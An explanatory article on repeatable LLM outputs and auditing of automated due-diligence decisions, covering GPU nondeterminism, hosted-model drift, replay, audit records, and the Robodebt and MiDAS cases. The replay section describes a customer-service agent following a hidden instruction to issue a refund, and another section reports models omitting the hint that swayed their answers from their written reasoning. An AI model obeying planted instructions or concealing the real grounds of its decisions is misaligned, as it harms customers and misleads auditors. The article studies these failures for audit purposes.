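The check is fairly quick because a GPU can verify many known tokens in parallel, whereas it has to generate new ones in sequence. In the mixed batch, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens a second. When every request needed a repeatable answer, it recomputed between 0 and 11 per cent of the tokens, depending on the workload. It was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the eight workloads and 6 per cent slower in the other. The method would suit a bank that needs repeatable output for customer decisions but not for drafting emails. However, Gond and colleagues tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and a company can use the method only if it controls the server.

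### Hardware and software versions

A different GPU may also add numbers in a different order. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero under twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Results varied most for a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens.

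These runs used a common 16-bit number format. When the researchers used 32 bits, which greatly reduces rounding error, the variation on that test disappeared. Small differences remained on some other tests, because the extra digits make token changes rarer but don't fix the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues offer a version that calculates in 32 bits but stores the model in 16 to save memory. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) criticises such methods as slow and only statistically reproducible, and presents a faster system designed to fix the order of addition, including across GPU types.

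When Suzuki's pipeline moved to another GPU model with the same software and settings, 34 of 776 labels changed. The search step had also picked different passages in some of these cases, but 30 labels changed with an identical prompt. Two machines with the new GPU model gave identical results eleven days apart. According to work by Pape and colleagues, cited in *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), the serving program and the versions of its software libraries also affect the output.

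Operators can make the output repeatable by keeping the GPU model, drivers, software and settings fixed, and by storing the model and its complete software environment. This works as long as the hardware is available. Suzuki points out that manufacturers must keep technical documentation on medical devices for at least ten years, and a particular GPU may not be on sale for that long. Once the hardware is unavailable, the stored output is the only exact copy of the result.

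### Are smaller models more repeatable?

A bank might hope to avoid much of this work by choosing a small model, as Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) recommend for regulated work in *LLM Output Drift*. They tested five models on three financial tasks at two temperatures, running each combination 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. The models answered questions about the annual reports of three American banks, wrote short client messages in a fixed format, and turned questions into database queries. The table gives the percentage of identical outputs at temperature zero.

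| Model | Annual reports | Client messages | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3 | 87.5 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that the output of very large models varies because of the architecture itself. They call GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters, unsuitable for regulated finance however it is configured.

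The data don't support such a strong claim. With 16 runs, a score of 100 per cent is compatible with a true rate as low as 81 per cent. The five models also differ in much more than size. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, is a reasoning model, and Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning models varied much more than others of similar size. Even within the table, repeatability doesn't consistently fall as size increases, since Llama was more repeatable than Mistral Medium, which the paper lists as smaller.

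The models also ran on different serving systems. Qwen ran locally on a program called Ollama, while the other four ran on IBM's cloud platform, where the researchers could not see which other requests shared a batch. This difference can't fully explain the results, because Granite was perfectly repeatable on the same platform as GPT-OSS. But the platform may have served those two models differently, and the study could not separate the model's effect from the server's. Both researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite.

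Experiments that changed only the serving conditions suggest the opposite. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests on an 8-billion-parameter model, first one at a time and then under load. The outputs typically agreed for hundreds of tokens and then diverged, although some matched to the end. Outputs from the small models in Yuan and colleagues' experiment also diverged. The 235-billion-parameter model, however, gave the same answer 1,000 times after Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of addition.

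Smaller models may still vary less on a server without such a fix. Suzuki sent shorter prompts to 14 hosted services, and only three returned every output unchanged within a day. Those three ran what Suzuki describes as the smallest models. Short answers also help because they offer fewer chances for a near-tie, which may be why most of the models did so well on database queries. But a bank that can fix the server has little reason to accept a weaker model just to get repeatable output. Khatchadourian and Franco did not measure whether the repeatable answers were correct.

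### What hosted providers offer

Customers of a hosted model can't choose the serving software or the GPU. According to *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Atil and colleagues found in 2024 that repeated requests to such services produced different outputs and accuracy scores, even under supposedly deterministic settings. In October 2026 Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud platform. Suzuki sent each of the 14 combinations the same 70 prompts five times a day on two days. All 14 gave varying outputs for at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one label.

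The table shows a selection from the first day, with Suzuki's own server in the last row for comparison.

| Model and route | Accepts temperature zero | Accepts a seed | Prompts with changed labels, of 70 | Prompts with changed evidence, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | No | Yes | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | No | Yes | 14 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | No | No | 11 | 23 |
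| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | Yes | No | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google | Ignores it | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, batch-invariant | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The settings a service accepts are evidently a poor guide to how repeatable its output is. Gemini ignored the temperature setting, yet none of its labels changed, while the labels from both GPT-6 models varied even though the models accepted a seed. OpenAI has described its seeds as "best effort". Reducing the model's reasoning increased the number of changed labels in seven of the eight combinations where Suzuki could try it. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI, the number rose from 14 to 42.

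Changes in the evidence column may worry an auditor more than changes in the labels. Claude Opus 5.5 cited different passages on 23 prompts, twice as many as the prompts where it changed the label. A reviewer could therefore approve the same recommendation twice after reading different grounds for it each time.

Providers can also change a model without changing its name, as may have happened with Claude Opus 4.6, whose error rate on the invented spacecraft law dropped within a month. The usual remedy is to request a dated version if the provider offers one, such as the 1 October 2025 version of Claude Haiku 4.5. But this keeps only the model constant. When Suzuki used that version through Anthropic's and Amazon's services, the full outputs differed on 31 prompts with Anthropic's and 2 with Amazon's. Faults in the serving software can have similar effects. Khatchadourian and Franco mention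 one, reported by Anthropic in September 2025, that produced anomalies in Claude's output only at certain batch sizes.

A short test can miss slow changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but the label changed from the first day to the second for one prompt through one route and two prompts through the other. Suzuki could not tell why, because a customer sees only the answers. A bank can check for such changes by running a fixed set of old files every day, but if the answers already vary, it must run each file several times to distinguish a real change from chance.

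Fixed versions also expire. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists a launch date of 16 April 2026 and an end of life no earlier than 16 April 2027. Suzuki cites a Google release note of 8 October 2026, according to which requests for the deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash go automatically to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer who did nothing would keep getting answers from a different model. An organisation that must repeat a decision exactly after several years therefore needs a model whose files it can keep, which in practice means running an open model on its own hardware.

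### Retrieved documents and live sources

Even a repeatable model will give different answers to different prompts. Many pipelines search a large file for the most relevant passages and pass only those to the model, so a change in the search results changes the prompt. To save time, search software often uses an approximate index, which finds most of the best matches without comparing every passage. Suzuki built one such index twice from the same data in Elasticsearch, a common search program, and 3 of 33 searches returned different results. Keyword rankings also changed after someone added a document and then deleted it, because the program kept traces of it.

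For a single customer's file, the simplest remedy is to compare the question with every passage. Suzuki's pipeline did this and retrieved the same passages every time. This exact search takes longer on a very large collection, where a deeper approximate search can be a good compromise. With another index program, raising the search depth from 10 to 100 made every rebuild of the index return the same results.

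Passages with equal scores need a fixed order too. Khatchadourian and Franco sorted passages by score, then by section of the annual report, then by identification number. They attribute part of the variation in earlier tests at temperature zero to retrieval order, yet they report in an appendix to the same paper that changing the order had no effect. The benefit is therefore uncertain, but fixing the order adds almost no work.

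Live sources such as news searches, company registers and sanctions lists change for good reasons. A stored copy, like the search results that Chernakov and colleagues reused, lets the bank repeat an old case. The bank should not use that copy for a new decision, because a list saved on Monday won't contain a name that the authorities added on Tuesday. The pipeline should therefore make the user choose between repeating an old case and checking a customer again.

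### Parsers and retries

The text extracted from a document can also vary between runs. A parser, the program that extracts the text, can usually copy it exactly from a digital document, but scanned pages need character recognition, which may itself use a model. When Suzuki turned off batch invariance for that step and processed 16 documents at once, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents and for none of the 294 digital ones. A digit in a shareholding could then be misread in one run and not in the next, even if the decision model worked perfectly both times. The parser therefore needs the same fixed versions and repeatable serving as the decision model.

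Retries are an easily overlooked source of variation. If a model's answer doesn't fit the required format, a pipeline will often resend the request until one does, so the result depends on which attempt happened to pass. With a fully deterministic model, an identical request will fail in the same way. The bank can instead decide in advance what follows a failure, for example trying a second, fixed prompt once and then passing the case to a person if that fails too.

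Backup systems need a similar rule. Suzuki's pipeline switches to a second character-recognition model if the first one's output is cut short. This switch is repeatable because the trigger depends only on the document. If the pipeline instead switched after 30 seconds without an answer, the same file might go to a different model on a busy day. For a decision about a customer, letting the file wait is usually better than switching on a time limit.

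## Recording and re-running decisions for an audit

An auditor can examine a past decision by reading the record the pipeline stored at the time, or by replaying the case, which means running it again under stated conditions and comparing the result with that record. A complete record shows what happened, even if the process was not deterministic, but not what would have happened on other facts. For example, if a bank refused a trading company whose owner once appeared in a fraud report, the record may show that the model read the report. To learn whether the bank would have refused the company anyway, the auditor has to run the case again without the report.

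### Playbacks and reruns

A replay can be a playback, which runs the pipeline's ordinary code again but gives it the model's stored responses, or a rerun, in which the model processes the case again.

A playback works even with a model whose answers vary, because it uses recorded responses instead of calling the model. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), the code and settings must stay the same, and the code must behave the same way whenever it receives the same responses. The paper also requires that the record contain every response from a model or outside service, and that the software check that each response goes to the request that originally produced it. In *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, Mudasiru (2026) describes a tool that intercepts all of an agent's outside traffic and later plays it back with no network access, and reports perfect fidelity in 250 playbacks.

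A playback tests the code around the model. The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) has a strict mode that compares each new event with the stored one and reports the first mismatch. This exposes problems such as a step that reads the computer's clock. A bank could also play an old case back through its current code. If the stored shareholdings now lead to a different result, someone has changed the ownership rule.

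Only a rerun can show how the model responds to a different file, and an exact rerun requires the original model, software and hardware. Product labels do not always make clear whether a tool performs such a rerun. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on software for recording AI agents, describes an "exact" mode that runs the case again with the same model files and data. In a later *NovaFabric* paper (2026), the "exact" mode runs nothing and only reports whether the record meets the conditions for an exact rerun. The later paper calls rerunning a hosted model's prompt after a month "a new experiment".

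Even a perfect match shows only that the result is consistent with the stored inputs. *Proof of Execution* (2026) points out that the outside world may have changed by the time of the replay.

### Five tests for an auditor

Suppose a bank's pipeline cleared a company in March, and in October the bank learns that a sanctioned person owns most of the company. The auditor can start by recomputing the decision from the stored inputs. A different result is reliable evidence of a change or a faulty record only if the pipeline is deterministic. If outputs vary, the auditor can still learn much from repeated runs. If 20 reruns produce 17 flags and 3 clearances, the March clearance was possible but unlucky, and the pipeline would usually have flagged the same file for investigation. If none of the 20 reruns clears the company, something has probably changed, because the auditor can say with 95 per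 cent confidence that the pipeline now clears that file at most about 14 per cent of the time.

The auditor can also change one fact, such as the owner's nationality, and see whether the decision changes. A deterministic pipeline needs one run with each nationality. If the same input can produce different outputs, the auditor has to run each version repeatedly and compare how often the pipeline flags the company. A few runs are enough to distinguish rates of 10 and 90 per cent, but reliably distinguishing 10 from 30 per cent takes about 60 runs of each version. The auditor must repeat this for every fact of interest.

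This test can mislead even when the system is deterministic. In a borderline file, any change to the prompt can tip the decision, even reordering an address, so the auditor should also try changes that ought to make no difference. If those change the decision too, the nationality may have no special importance. Changing a fact can also lead the model to request lookups whose results were not stored in the original run. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how a replay handles such requests.

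Before a new version goes live, the bank can run old cases through it. If both versions are deterministic, every changed decision comes from the update, and staff can examine the changed files one by one. If outputs vary between runs, some decisions would have changed without the update. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026), about a system of trading agents, measures this background variation by rerunning the unchanged prompt on stored inputs, then compares it with the effect of a new prompt. Each experiment costs tens of dollars. If rerunning a bank's old version changes 30 of 1,000 decisions and running the new version changes 50, the update probably accounts for about 20 of the 50. To identify which 20, the bank would have to run the changed files several times under both versions.

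An auditor can trace an error to one step only if the system stored the output of every step. In the earlier sanctions example, the model read a blocked shareholder's 25 per cent stake as 15 per cent. The auditor can correct that figure and re-run the remaining steps. If the rule now blocks the company, the misreading caused the clearance.

Finding the step that caused a bad outcome is harder when later steps vary. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The payment is the visible mistake, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. Shah's method keeps the steps before a chosen point as recorded, lets the model take the chosen step again, and runs the rest many times to see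 how often the bad outcome still occurs. Re-running from an early, harmless step can also reduce the number of bad outcomes, because the model then takes the later, faulty step again and may choose differently. The method therefore identifies the last step at which a fresh attempt still makes a clear difference to the outcome.

Some errors happen only if two steps both go wrong. For these, Shah averages each step's effect over the possible combinations of the other steps, which gives its Shapley value. In an invented case with two faulty steps and one harmless one, the faulty steps scored 0.44 and 0.45 and the harmless one about 0, which together come close to the true total of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on invented cases with known causes, and it does not cover tools with real side effects. It also needs many runs for each step, so it would suit an inquiry into one serious error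 better than routine checks. Asking a language model to find the faulty step by reading the transcript takes much less computation, but the best accuracy on a 2025 benchmark that Shah cites was only about 14 per cent.

Once the auditor knows the cause, the bank has to find every other case with the same error. If a deterministic step misreads one layout of register extract, the bank can correct the step, rerun every file with that layout and list the decisions that change. A model whose output varies may misread the layout in only 30 per cent of runs. Rerunning each file once would then reveal the problem in about 30 per cent of the files, and rerunning each five times would reveal it in about 83 per cent. The model may also misread a file in a rerun that it read correctly the first time, so the bank has to compare the stored shareholdings with the original documents to find the errors that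 were actually made.

A bad input is easier to follow if the record shows which steps used it. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, give each step an identity:

$$k_v = h(\sigma_v, x_v, \{k_u : u \in \operatorname{pred}(v)\})$$

Here $\sigma_v$ is the specification of step $v$, $x_v$ is its own input, and the $k_u$ are the identities of the steps that feed into $v$. The function $h$ turns these into a short fingerprint. If the bank corrects a register extract, the fingerprint changes for every step that depended on the extract and for no others, so the bank can redo only the affected steps.

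Rosen and Rosen, who work for a company called ThruWire, tested this by changing staffing material that had no bearing on a health-policy memo. The system with recorded dependencies left the memo untouched in all three runs. Two versions without them rewrote the memo every time and brought in the irrelevant material in five of six runs. The test was tiny, and the result largely follows from the design because the successful system had the list of dependencies, but it is still a good reason to record them.

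### How many runs, and what to compare

An auditor who re-runs a decision has to choose how many runs to make and which part of the output to compare. Khatchadourian's study covered 2,957 runs of 12 configurations, each pairing a model with one task. Claude Sonnet 4 on data handling, with three runs per case, was the configuration mentioned earlier that had 84 per cent repeatability for decisions but 26 per cent for the order of tool calls.

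Such percentages depend on the number of runs. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. The probability that $k$ runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

because all of them must give the first answer or all of them the second. For three runs, this is 0.729 + 0.001, or 73 per cent. For eight runs it is about 43 per cent, although the model is the same. In the study, hosted models ran three times per case and local models eight times. The local model GPT-OSS 20B also repeated its decision on 84 per cent of data-handling cases, but over eight runs, so it was probably more repeatable than Claude Sonnet 4. A bank that compares two suppliers should give both the same number of runs.

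The choice of what to compare matters just as much, because comparing only the decisions can miss differences in the model's other actions. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, a trade had a negative price, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided to quarantine it in all three runs. It called the tool that refers a case to a person only in the first run.

*DFAH-Bench* made the comparison more detailed in July 2026, with two newer models and three runs per case. The table gives the average percentage of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

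| What the two runs must have in common | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| The names and order of the tools | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| The names, order, arguments and results | 51.5 | 45.0 |

Some of the differences in the last row are only in wording, but others affect what evidence the model finds. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. In two of them, its search for earlier fixes found an entry summarising 50 similar cases, but in the other it searched for a slightly different phrase and found nothing. An auditor can see this only if the record includes the arguments and results of each tool call.

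### What to store

The record has to support both reading and replaying the case. For a due diligence pipeline, it should contain at least the following.

| What to store | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Documents, extracted text and search results, with dates | What the pipeline had in front of it |
| Versions of the model, prompts, rules, policies and software | Whether something has changed, and which other cases used a faulty version |
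| Settings in the request that the software actually sent | Under what conditions to repeat the run |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and result | Whether the model looked up the right company, and what it found |
| Failed attempts and retries | Whether the accepted answer was the first or the fifth |
| The exit check's result on each condition | Why the pipeline accepted the answer |
| The reviewer's name, action and reasons, and the recommendation they saw | Whether a person overrode the system, and on what grounds |

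A survey of existing log formats in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) found none that combined a decision's context, logic and timing with a record of human overrides. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) suggests that the database require a named reviewer and a reason for each intervention. It also recommends database accounts that can add entries but not change or delete them.

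The record should also include rejected options. *Brain API* (2026) compared its own detailed decision record with an ordinary log containing one proposal and one verdict. The detailed record contained answers to all six of an auditor's questions, and the log contained answers to two. The comparison favors the detailed record, which has fields for these questions, but two of the four answers missing from the log concerned rejected options. In a sanctions check, the rejected options would include people with similar names whom the matching step ruled out.

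Failed attempts need particular care, because a tool may report an error after changing something. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the runs that a team excludes from its statistics, along with the reason for excluding them and any replacement attempt. It also warns against logging every fragment of generated text, because the decisions become hard to find among thousands of events.

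Files kept for an audit need to be organised, not just stored in one large folder. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records from an automated system for developing trading strategies, using a language model as the auditor to look for specific evidence. When the files were ordered by stage and linked to each other, the model found all the evidence and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. When the same files were not organised this way, the model found 43 per cent of the evidence and the researchers could replay none of the decisions.

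The record also has to be accurate, and Khatchadourian's own logs show how errors can enter it. The logs listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it entered a default label without marking it as a default. A model that gave an unreadable answer every time would therefore have looked perfectly repeatable. The software also rewrote the logs of cases where the decision had changed between runs and left the tool outputs empty, so it lost the evidence in the cases an auditor would most want to examine.

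Comparing repeated runs will not reveal such faults if each record has the same gap. *DFAH-Bench* deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs, and the records still agreed perfectly even with every call gone. A check for required tools caught the omissions in only 24 runs, because the other 24 came from cases that required no tools. Comparing each record with a second log, kept by the component that carried out the calls, caught the omissions in all 48. A bank can apply the same principle to settings by logging the outgoing request instead of copying values from the settings file.

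### Records in a customer-identity audit

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe the use of such records in a working system. Their agents checked the identity of applicants for an American consumer credit product. About four in five cases went through on the same day without human review. In the earlier process, people worked across several systems and left unstructured notes, so the lender could reconstruct the reasons for only some decisions.

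The new system had a similar problem at first. It logged every tool call but not the case number, so an auditor starting from a refused applicant could not reliably find the lookups behind the refusal. This was serious because American lenders have to tell refused applicants the actual reasons. The team then added the case number to every tool call, which let internal audit reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case. The team had to change and retest every existing tool to do this, so a bank would do better to require case numbers before anyone builds the tools.

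The lender's internal auditors also found an error that the system's monitoring had missed. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but nobody had yet approved the new policy, so the agents kept putting those applicants through the unnecessary check. The system now records the identifier, version and retrieval time of each policy document, which should make it possible to list the cases affected by such a delay. The paper is inconsistent about whether the approval step caused this failure or was part of the response to it.

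Guda and colleagues also propose checking the record before a decision takes effect. If an entry is missing or the record doesn't show which policy applied, the case goes to a person. They prove that this check detects every breach of their five control rules, but the proof assumes that every tool call goes through the logging software. If a script calls a tool directly, the call isn't recorded. The lender's audit records are confidential, so outsiders must rely on the paper's account of how well the system worked.

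### The model's written reasons

Most records also contain the model's explanation of its decision. An auditor can use it as a guide to what to check, but not as proof of what caused the decision, because the model generates it like any other text and may omit the deciding fact. An explanation written after the decision cannot have influenced it, and reasoning written beforehand may have done so but can still be incomplete.

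Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a bank would need evidence about its own model before relying on that model's stated reasons.

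A model can also give different reasons for the same decision. In the *DFAH-Bench* case with the different searches, Claude Sonnet 5 referred the matter to a person in all three runs but worded its reason differently each time. The differences may be harmless, but an auditor who has only one of the three texts cannot judge that.

The auditor can compare each statement with the stored evidence. If the model wrote that an account exceeded a limit, the record should contain the balance, the limit and the dates they apply to. This shows whether the statement is true, but a true statement may have played no part in the decision. To test whether it did, the auditor can remove the fact and rerun the case, as in the test with the owner's nationality. If the decision stays the same, the fact was not necessary for it, although it may have been one of several sufficient grounds.

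### Checking a secret rule

The tests so far require access to the pipeline, which customers and the public rarely have. A bank or tax office may have good reason to keep a rule secret, because people could use it to avoid investigation. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) explain how an organisation can prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing it. They call this procedural regularity, which means that everyone faces the same procedure and nobody designed it to disadvantage a particular person.

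The method starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In a simple version, the bank combines its rule $R$ with a secret random number $r$ and publishes the result of a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse:

$$c = H(R, r)$$

The published value $c$ doesn't reveal the rule, and the random number prevents outsiders from guessing likely rules and checking them against $c$. The bank also can't find a different rule that gives the same value, so if it publishes $c$ before making any decisions, it can't rewrite the rule later to suit a particular customer.

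The bank makes a similar commitment to each customer's data. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the proof establishes that the bank knows a rule and a set of data that match the published commitments, and that the rule gives this decision on those data. Each customer can check the proof against the same value of $c$. A court can still order the bank to reveal the rule, then check that it matches the published commitment.

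The bank also has to commit to any random numbers in advance. Otherwise it could repeat a random draw until it liked the result. Fixing the numbers makes the procedure deterministic, so a proof can cover it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) applies similar tools to secret records under secret rules and adds protection against backdating.

The proof does not show that the rule is fair or that the data are correct. It also has to cover every calculation, which is far easier for a short ownership rule than for a language model that performs billions of calculations per token. A bank might therefore prove only that it applied the 50 Percent Rule correctly and leave the model's reading of the share register outside the proof.

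## What human reviewers catch that automated checks miss

A pipeline can apply the same rule to everyone, keep a complete record and still be wrong in most cases. Public benefit schemes in Australia and Michigan are well-documented examples because officials later reviewed the decisions. Both schemes involved staff at some stages, so they show when a person helps and when they merely repeat the software's mistake.

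### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, which began with pilots in 2015 and ran for about four years. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread the person's annual pay evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they couldn't.

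Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses the job, and lives on benefits with no earnings for the second half. The software calculates

$$\frac{13 \times 2000 + 13 \times 0}{26} = 1000$$

and assumes that the person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

| | True income per fortnight | Income reported to the department | Averaged income | Apparent undeclared income |
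|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, in work | A$2,000 | None required | A$1,000 | None |
| Second half, on benefits | A$0 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The person reported everything correctly, yet seems to have hidden A$13,000. If each of those dollars reduced the benefit by 50 cents (a rate invented for simplicity), the debt would be A$6,500, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty would add A$650. The average is also A$1,000 too low in each fortnight of the first half, but this doesn't offset the debt because the person wasn't claiming benefits then.

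Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had a very similar history. She worked full time for six months, then received a student benefit while studying. Few recipients with earnings had the steady income that averaging relies on. The researcher who analysed the benefit data for the later Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, writes on Austaxpolicy that the share was under 3 per cent for those on youth payments and about 5 per cent for those on the main unemployment benefit. Among people whose income varied, more than 80 per cent had fortnights when their income differed from their average by over A$200.

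The averaging was perfectly repeatable because it was only a division. The online platform around it was less reliable. It sometimes deleted income people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Fixing those faults would have made the process more consistent but left the main error in place.

The department had once handled such discrepancies much better. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that a mismatch with the tax data used to only start an inquiry. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. Officers sometimes used averages, but often with the recipient's agreement that the result was about right. A phone call would have been enough to learn that the job in the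 example had ended at midyear.

Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year in this way. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, and it left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would respond online. The pilots had already shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Many former recipients had moved house and never saw the letter. Others logged in and confirmed the employer's annual figure, which was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online scheme, according to findings quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

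Putting staff back into the process would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff still relied on the tax data if the recipient didn't respond. A clerk who has only the averaged figure will calculate the same debt as the software. The old reviews worked better because officers could get payslips and ask questions.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services recognised the error before the scheme began. In late 2014 they advised that averaging might not comply with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The proposal sent to cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme and concluded that it complied with law and policy. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official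 had intentionally misled another department's staff during work on the cabinet proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's office was independent, but it relied on the departments for information about the legal advice.

A reviewer who sees one file at a time may also mistake a faulty rule for an isolated error, so someone has to collect the complaints and notice that they are alike. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving frontline staff better ways to report problems to managers and publishing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. Publishing the rules would have helped a great deal here, because anyone who knew the benefits system could have spotted the problem in the formula within minutes.

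### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify and penalise fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. According to a summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeal ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the system's logic trees treated failure to return a questionnaire and certain multiple-choice answers as fraud. Benefits stopped at once, and most claimants learned of the finding only after the time to appeal had run out, according to a summary of the court's 2019 ruling in the same litigation, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*.

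The system's two often-quoted error rates, 93 per cent without human involvement and 44 per cent with it, are both genuine but come from different reviews. The Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers behind the 93 per cent, which comes from a partial review in 2016. (The summary of the 2019 ruling attributes this review to the state's Auditor General, whereas the trade unions' article attributes it to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency.) The 44 per cent comes from the complete review, which the agency announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That review also includes a figure for the cases that the computer resolved by itself.

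| Review | How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% (20,965) |
| Complete, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Complete, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The fair comparison is therefore between 85 and 44 per cent. This difference doesn't prove that the investigators prevented half of the errors, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staffed cases as including contact with the claimant. The other group probably had a higher share of people who never answered, perhaps because a letter went to an old address, and those were the people the software was most likely to accuse wrongly.

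In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The figures also leave out 4,955 cases that went through appeals, and the agency was reviewing its own decisions. Still, a 44 per cent error rate after an investigator has looked at the case is terrible for an accusation of fraud.

The reasons for the reversals explain why the staff didn't do better. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists them for the first 14,454 cases in the review that had involved staff. The agency had reversed 6,872 of these, and in 72 per cent of the reversals the original finding relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter. Robodebt made the same mistake on a larger scale. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for six weeks and then lost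 the job would average $600 a week over the 13-week quarter, and would appear to have worked during the seven weeks of unemployment. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so some of the reversals show only that proof was missing, not that the person was innocent.

Staff and software had used the same faulty method. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the claimants allege that the agency applied rigid decision trees through either its software or its employees. If that is right, the employees added little except delay. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, or about 1,030 cases, the agency reached the claimant during the review and obtained new information. In 7.5 per cent, useful information had arrived after the original decision,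 but nobody had considered it.

Which errors people find also depends on which errors their employer counts. In March 2026, Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* reported that Michigan was using an AI tool to help staff check food-aid cases line by line before paying. Under a new federal law, a state's share of the cost depends on its payment error rate, which does not include wrongly rejected applications. A state that uses the tool only to lower this rate has no financial reason to look for people it has wrongly turned away.

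### Five kinds of error a person can catch

In due diligence, a human reviewer can find facts that are not in the file. A trading company might submit a valid registration, a clean list of owners and a signed lease for a warehouse. An analyst who phones the landlord learns that the company gave up the warehouse in the spring. Rerunning the software or checking the file's format would not reveal this, because the file is complete and consistent.

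A database lookup can find such a fact if somebody has recorded it, for instance in a register of dissolved companies. A model that can search the web may find a local news report that no database contains. Software could write to the landlord, but only if the bank had allowed it to and something had raised a doubt about the lease. An experienced analyst may have that doubt because a previous customer used the same address. For now, people have a clear advantage with facts that nobody has written down.

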